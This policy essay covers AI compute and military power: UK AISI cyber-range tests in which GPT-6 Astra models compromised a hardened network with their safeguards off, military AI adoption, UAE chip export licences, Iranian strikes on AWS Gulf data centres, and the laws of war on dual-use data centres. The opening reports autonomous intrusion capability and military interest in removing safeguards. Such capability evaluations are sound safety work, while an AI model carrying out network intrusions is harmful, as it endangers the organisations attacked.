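The best recent evidence that the most advanced models matter to armed forces comes from cybersecurity. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests on its hardest practice network, a simulated company with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long and cost $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

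The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most organisations' networks. Another evaluator, Irregular, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tasks, but neither solved any challenge in the hardest group.

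Even with those reservations, the price is strikingly low. At $2 an hour each, $168 would rent five or six H100s for the length of the median run. Building the model is expensive, but running it is cheap. At the median price, $10 million would pay for about 60,000 runs. A country that can't train such a model can't get the same result with a few thousand chips unless it steals the model or waits for somebody to publish one as good. If published models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, anyone might be able to download a comparable one by the middle of 2027.

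The public gets these models with safeguards that a military customer might want turned off, at least for some units. The argument over who sets a model's limits therefore applies to cyber work as well as to weapons.

Long jobs of this kind would also raise the estimate of how many chips an army needs. GenAI.mil has about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). If each of them gave an AI agent one $168 job every working day, the bill would be $84 million a day, or about $21 billion a year. The four model contracts of 2025 together allow for $800 million. An army would need a noticeable part of the national stock of chips if all its staff delegated long tasks to agents, but hardly any of it if they only chatted with AI.

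### Why chips don't turn straight into military strength

The armed forces can take months to deploy a commercial AI model. OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform. According to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. The wait of more than 200 days far exceeded the strategy's target of 30, and was about twice the three-month lag of the best downloadable Chinese model. Soldiers could use Gemini in the meantime, but a laboratory lead of a few months gives an army little advantage if it takes seven months to install the product.

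Data is a further obstacle. Commercial models are trained mostly on public text, which contains little about a particular radar or a classified war plan. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department has begun to use versions of leading models tuned for military work. Tuning needs good examples, and extra chips don't speed up the preparation much because somebody with the right clearance has to find the examples, check them and decide who may see the result.

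People also have to learn to use the tools and judge when to trust their output. Only about a quarter of GenAI.mil's weekly users count as power users. Trust is harder to build for targeting than for paperwork. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than half that in snow. Newer software is presumably better, but officers need to know how much better it is and how weather affects its accuracy. Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than using imperfect systems.

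Command may be the tightest limit on the military's use of AI. The XVIII Airborne Corps set a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about possible targets, which would give each of the 20 people in its targeting cell 72 seconds per decision. More computing power could let Maven find targets faster, but the officers would then have even less time to notice its mistakes.

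## Gulf data centres as bargaining counters and as targets

The companies that rent computing to the Pentagon also run data centres abroad for banks, shops and governments. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Iran cited their supposed military role as the reason. The UAE had spent the previous year persuading Washington to let it host much larger ones.

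### Chips in exchange for investment

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to sell computing to other countries, much as they sell oil. Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati AI company G42, presented AI services as a possible export in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Both states have energy and capital, and Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to connect a data centre first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre in the Emirates takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

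Neither state makes advanced chips, so both need American permission to buy them. On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the diffusion framework and its quotas, President Trump joined the Emirati president in Abu Dhabi to unveil a planned AI campus. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase, led by G42 in a consortium with American partners. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a preliminary agreement could allow the Emirates to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In return, the Emirates promised to match the investment with spending on AI data centres in the United States and to stop others from diverting American technology.

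The Commerce Department granted the first large licences that November. It let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That is roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents for each company, about as many as in Huawei's big data centre at Horinger.

OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, runs about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi would power nearly half a million chips, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The full 5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s, compared with China's total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. Most of the campus is still at the planning stage. G42's data centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is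 preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

### The approved buyers

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for certain buyers in the Emirates. The table summarises the terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer in the Emirates | Needs a licence for AI chips? | Conditions |
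|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | State-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | Every end user must also have approval |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
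| Other companies | Yes | They can apply to join the list, and officials decide within 30 days |

The Bureau of Industry and Security also moved the Emirates into a group of favoured countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, which can buy some military goods without a licence. Freifeld notes that the Emirates are the only member outside the international export control regimes, and that Saudi Arabia is not in the group. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the Emirates' support in the war with Iran as one reason for the change.

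The Emirates built G42 as a national AI company. The US government is asking G42 and Core42 to become American companies by the April deadline. If they don't, they must apply again to stay on the list. American officials could presumably investigate and punish G42 more easily if it were American.

Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics fear Chinese companies will rent the computing power. One per cent of the campus's first gigawatt would be about 11,000 H100-equivalents, four times the rough estimate for all known orders by the Chinese military. The approvals don't override American controls on end uses, so the November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies presumably applies, but officials would still have to find out who the customers were.

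Under the old system, officials who distrusted G42 could object to each licence. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule prevents that debate inside the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

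Supporters can also argue that a refusal would push the Gulf towards Huawei. The threat is weak for now because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet China's demand, but it could become serious within the life of a campus that will take years to build.

### Hosting and owning

A host government can tax and inspect a data centre, require local partners, and insist that certain data stay inside the country. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a site can't easily move it and so has to stay on reasonable terms with the government.

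But the host still depends on foreign companies for models and chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that any model on a local machine falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it. The chips also wear out or become obsolete, and the host has to ask for replacements.

Before the chips arrive, Washington has more leverage because it can refuse to send them. Once they are running, the Emirates could threaten to seize the buildings or cut the power, which would worry any AI company if the 5-gigawatt campus were finished. But they could probably carry out the threat only once, because updates and the next generation of chips would stop coming. Hosting therefore seems more useful for winning moderate concessions, such as guaranteed computing for Emirati ministries, than for a confrontation with the United States.

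A country that hosts other people's computers also has to defend them.

### The attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran launched hundreds of missiles and drones at neighbouring countries. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian Shahed 136 drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates on 1 March. Another drone damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain, when it came down nearby. Some accounts date the strikes to 2 March. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

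The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage. AWS divides its Emirati region into three zones with separate data centres, so customers who keep copies in several zones can keep running if one fails. This works well against a fire or a power cut, which usually affects one site, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones together. Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* reports that customers had trouble with computing, storage and databases, and that even the undamaged zone had problems because some of its services relied on the other two. Lawfare describes outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the region.

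More attacks followed. In April a strike in Bahrain damaged Amazon's cloud business again, according to a Financial Times report cited in Reuters' *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. A status notice from the database company MongoDB, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), records that for months some customers there could neither run their systems nor move them elsewhere.

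On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was still effectively offline. By then most customers had restored their systems in other regions from backups or surviving copies. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no date for the return of full service.

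Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, and Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The Guards later threatened Microsoft, Google and Apple, and published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, according to Responsible Statecraft. Iran's military also publicly threatened Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster planned for OpenAI's use at the Abu Dhabi campus.

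### Insurance and delay

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times as much as before. Companies are also unlikely to recover their losses from Iran. Tech Policy Press cites a century-old precedent on undersea telegraph cables under which claims against a warring state would very probably fail.

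The Carnegie researchers also estimated what the war would do to the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in the Emirates over its life.

| | Without the war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra construction cost, excluding computers | None | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American data centre | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

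In the long war the Emirates falls from first to sixth of the ten countries in the study. The researchers call these estimates highly uncertain, and the insurance figures may be too low. The quoted price was 5% of the sum insured, five to ten times the rates in the table, so a company that had to insure its whole investment at that price would do much worse. But prices may have fallen since the first weeks of the war.

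The Emirates' main advantage is that it can build data centres quickly, but protecting them from attack could use up some of the time saved. The country has considered putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

In export law, a chip is dual-use because of what someone could do with it. Lawyers who study the conduct of war instead call a building dual-use if armed forces and civilians both use it, or if the armed forces plan to.

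The laws of war recognise only two kinds of object, civilian objects and military objectives, and forces may attack only the second kind. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian building becomes a military objective if it meets two conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

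Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the same test binds them as customary law. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of which one started the war.

Suppose an army rents one of the ten halls in a commercial data centre. The hall contributes to military action if the army processes intelligence or runs a targeting system there, but not if it keeps only the personnel files of civilian park rangers there. Just Security adds that a data centre is not a target just because engineers once trained a military model there. The army must still be using the building or be going to use it.

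The second condition depends on what the attacker gains. If the army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying this hall gains the attacker less, though according to Just Security the advantage would usually still count as definite. Destroying a hall that is running AI for current operations would gain the attacker more.

By this test, the case for treating Amazon's Gulf data centres as military targets is weak. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, but that doesn't make all its buildings targets. Fortune (2026) cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, during the strikes on Iran. Responsible Statecraft concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. But AWS has data centres around the world, and nobody has shown publicly that this work ran in the Gulf. American contractors generally have to keep the Pentagon's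 data in the United States or on its own premises, and secret work runs in isolated data centres. Some military use of the Gulf sites is still possible, because AI responds faster when it runs nearby.

An attacker must establish a building's role before striking it and, if in doubt, treat it as civilian, so Iran's stated purpose weakens its legal defence. If no armed force was using the data centres or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

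Even a careful attacker would struggle to find out whether a data centre is doing military work. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or where each one's work runs, and they can move that work between sites, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out. A hall that runs a targeting system may be doing civilian work a few days later.

### Weighing the harm to civilians

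Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the incidental civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as civilian harm when the target is mixed. The United States and Israel hold that the army's one hall makes the whole data centre a military objective, at least if nobody can hit one part without damaging the rest, so damage to the other nine halls doesn't count as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker has to weigh the loss of the nine civilian halls and spare them where feasible. The attacker might, for example, disable the army's servers with a cyberattack.

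The American view would have helped Iran if Iran had been able to prove military use. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write that the United States has done much to expand attacks on dual-use objects, and that most accounts trace the practice to American strikes on Iraq's power grid and bridges in 1991.

Both sides agree that an attacker has to count certain foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients if a hospital lost its systems. The inconvenience to people in Dubai who couldn't open their banking apps doesn't count. Whether destroyed civilian data counts as damage to an object is unsettled. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* raises the further question of whether data centre staff could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities.

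These rules could leave a specialised AI cluster more exposed than Amazon's ordinary data centres. If an army used Stargate UAE for its operations, an attacker could claim a large advantage from destroying it. Fewer hospitals and banks would presumably depend on it than on Amazon's centres.

Armed forces can reduce the danger by keeping their work out of civilian buildings, and the law requires them to take such precautions where feasible. South Korea has a separate military data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained ones for the Pentagon. But commercial clouds have chips and storage that state-owned centres often lack, which is Israel's argument for using them. A legal specialist told The Intercept (2026) that mixing military and civilian work could itself raise legal concerns if it made an attack more likely. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful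 targets, but also wants governments and operators to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming targets.

The Emirates will have to choose whether to keep military and commercial computing separate on its new campus. Its armed forces can now receive American AI chips without a licence. If they run military operations from halls they share with OpenAI's customers, Iran would have a much stronger legal case for attacking those halls than it had for attacking Amazon's data centres.

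Civilian customers can protect themselves by keeping copies of their data abroad, though the law may forbid it. Tech Policy Press reports that governments increasingly require sensitive public data to stay inside their borders, partly to keep it out of foreign control. In a small country, a ministry that follows such a rule must keep every copy where the same drones can reach it.
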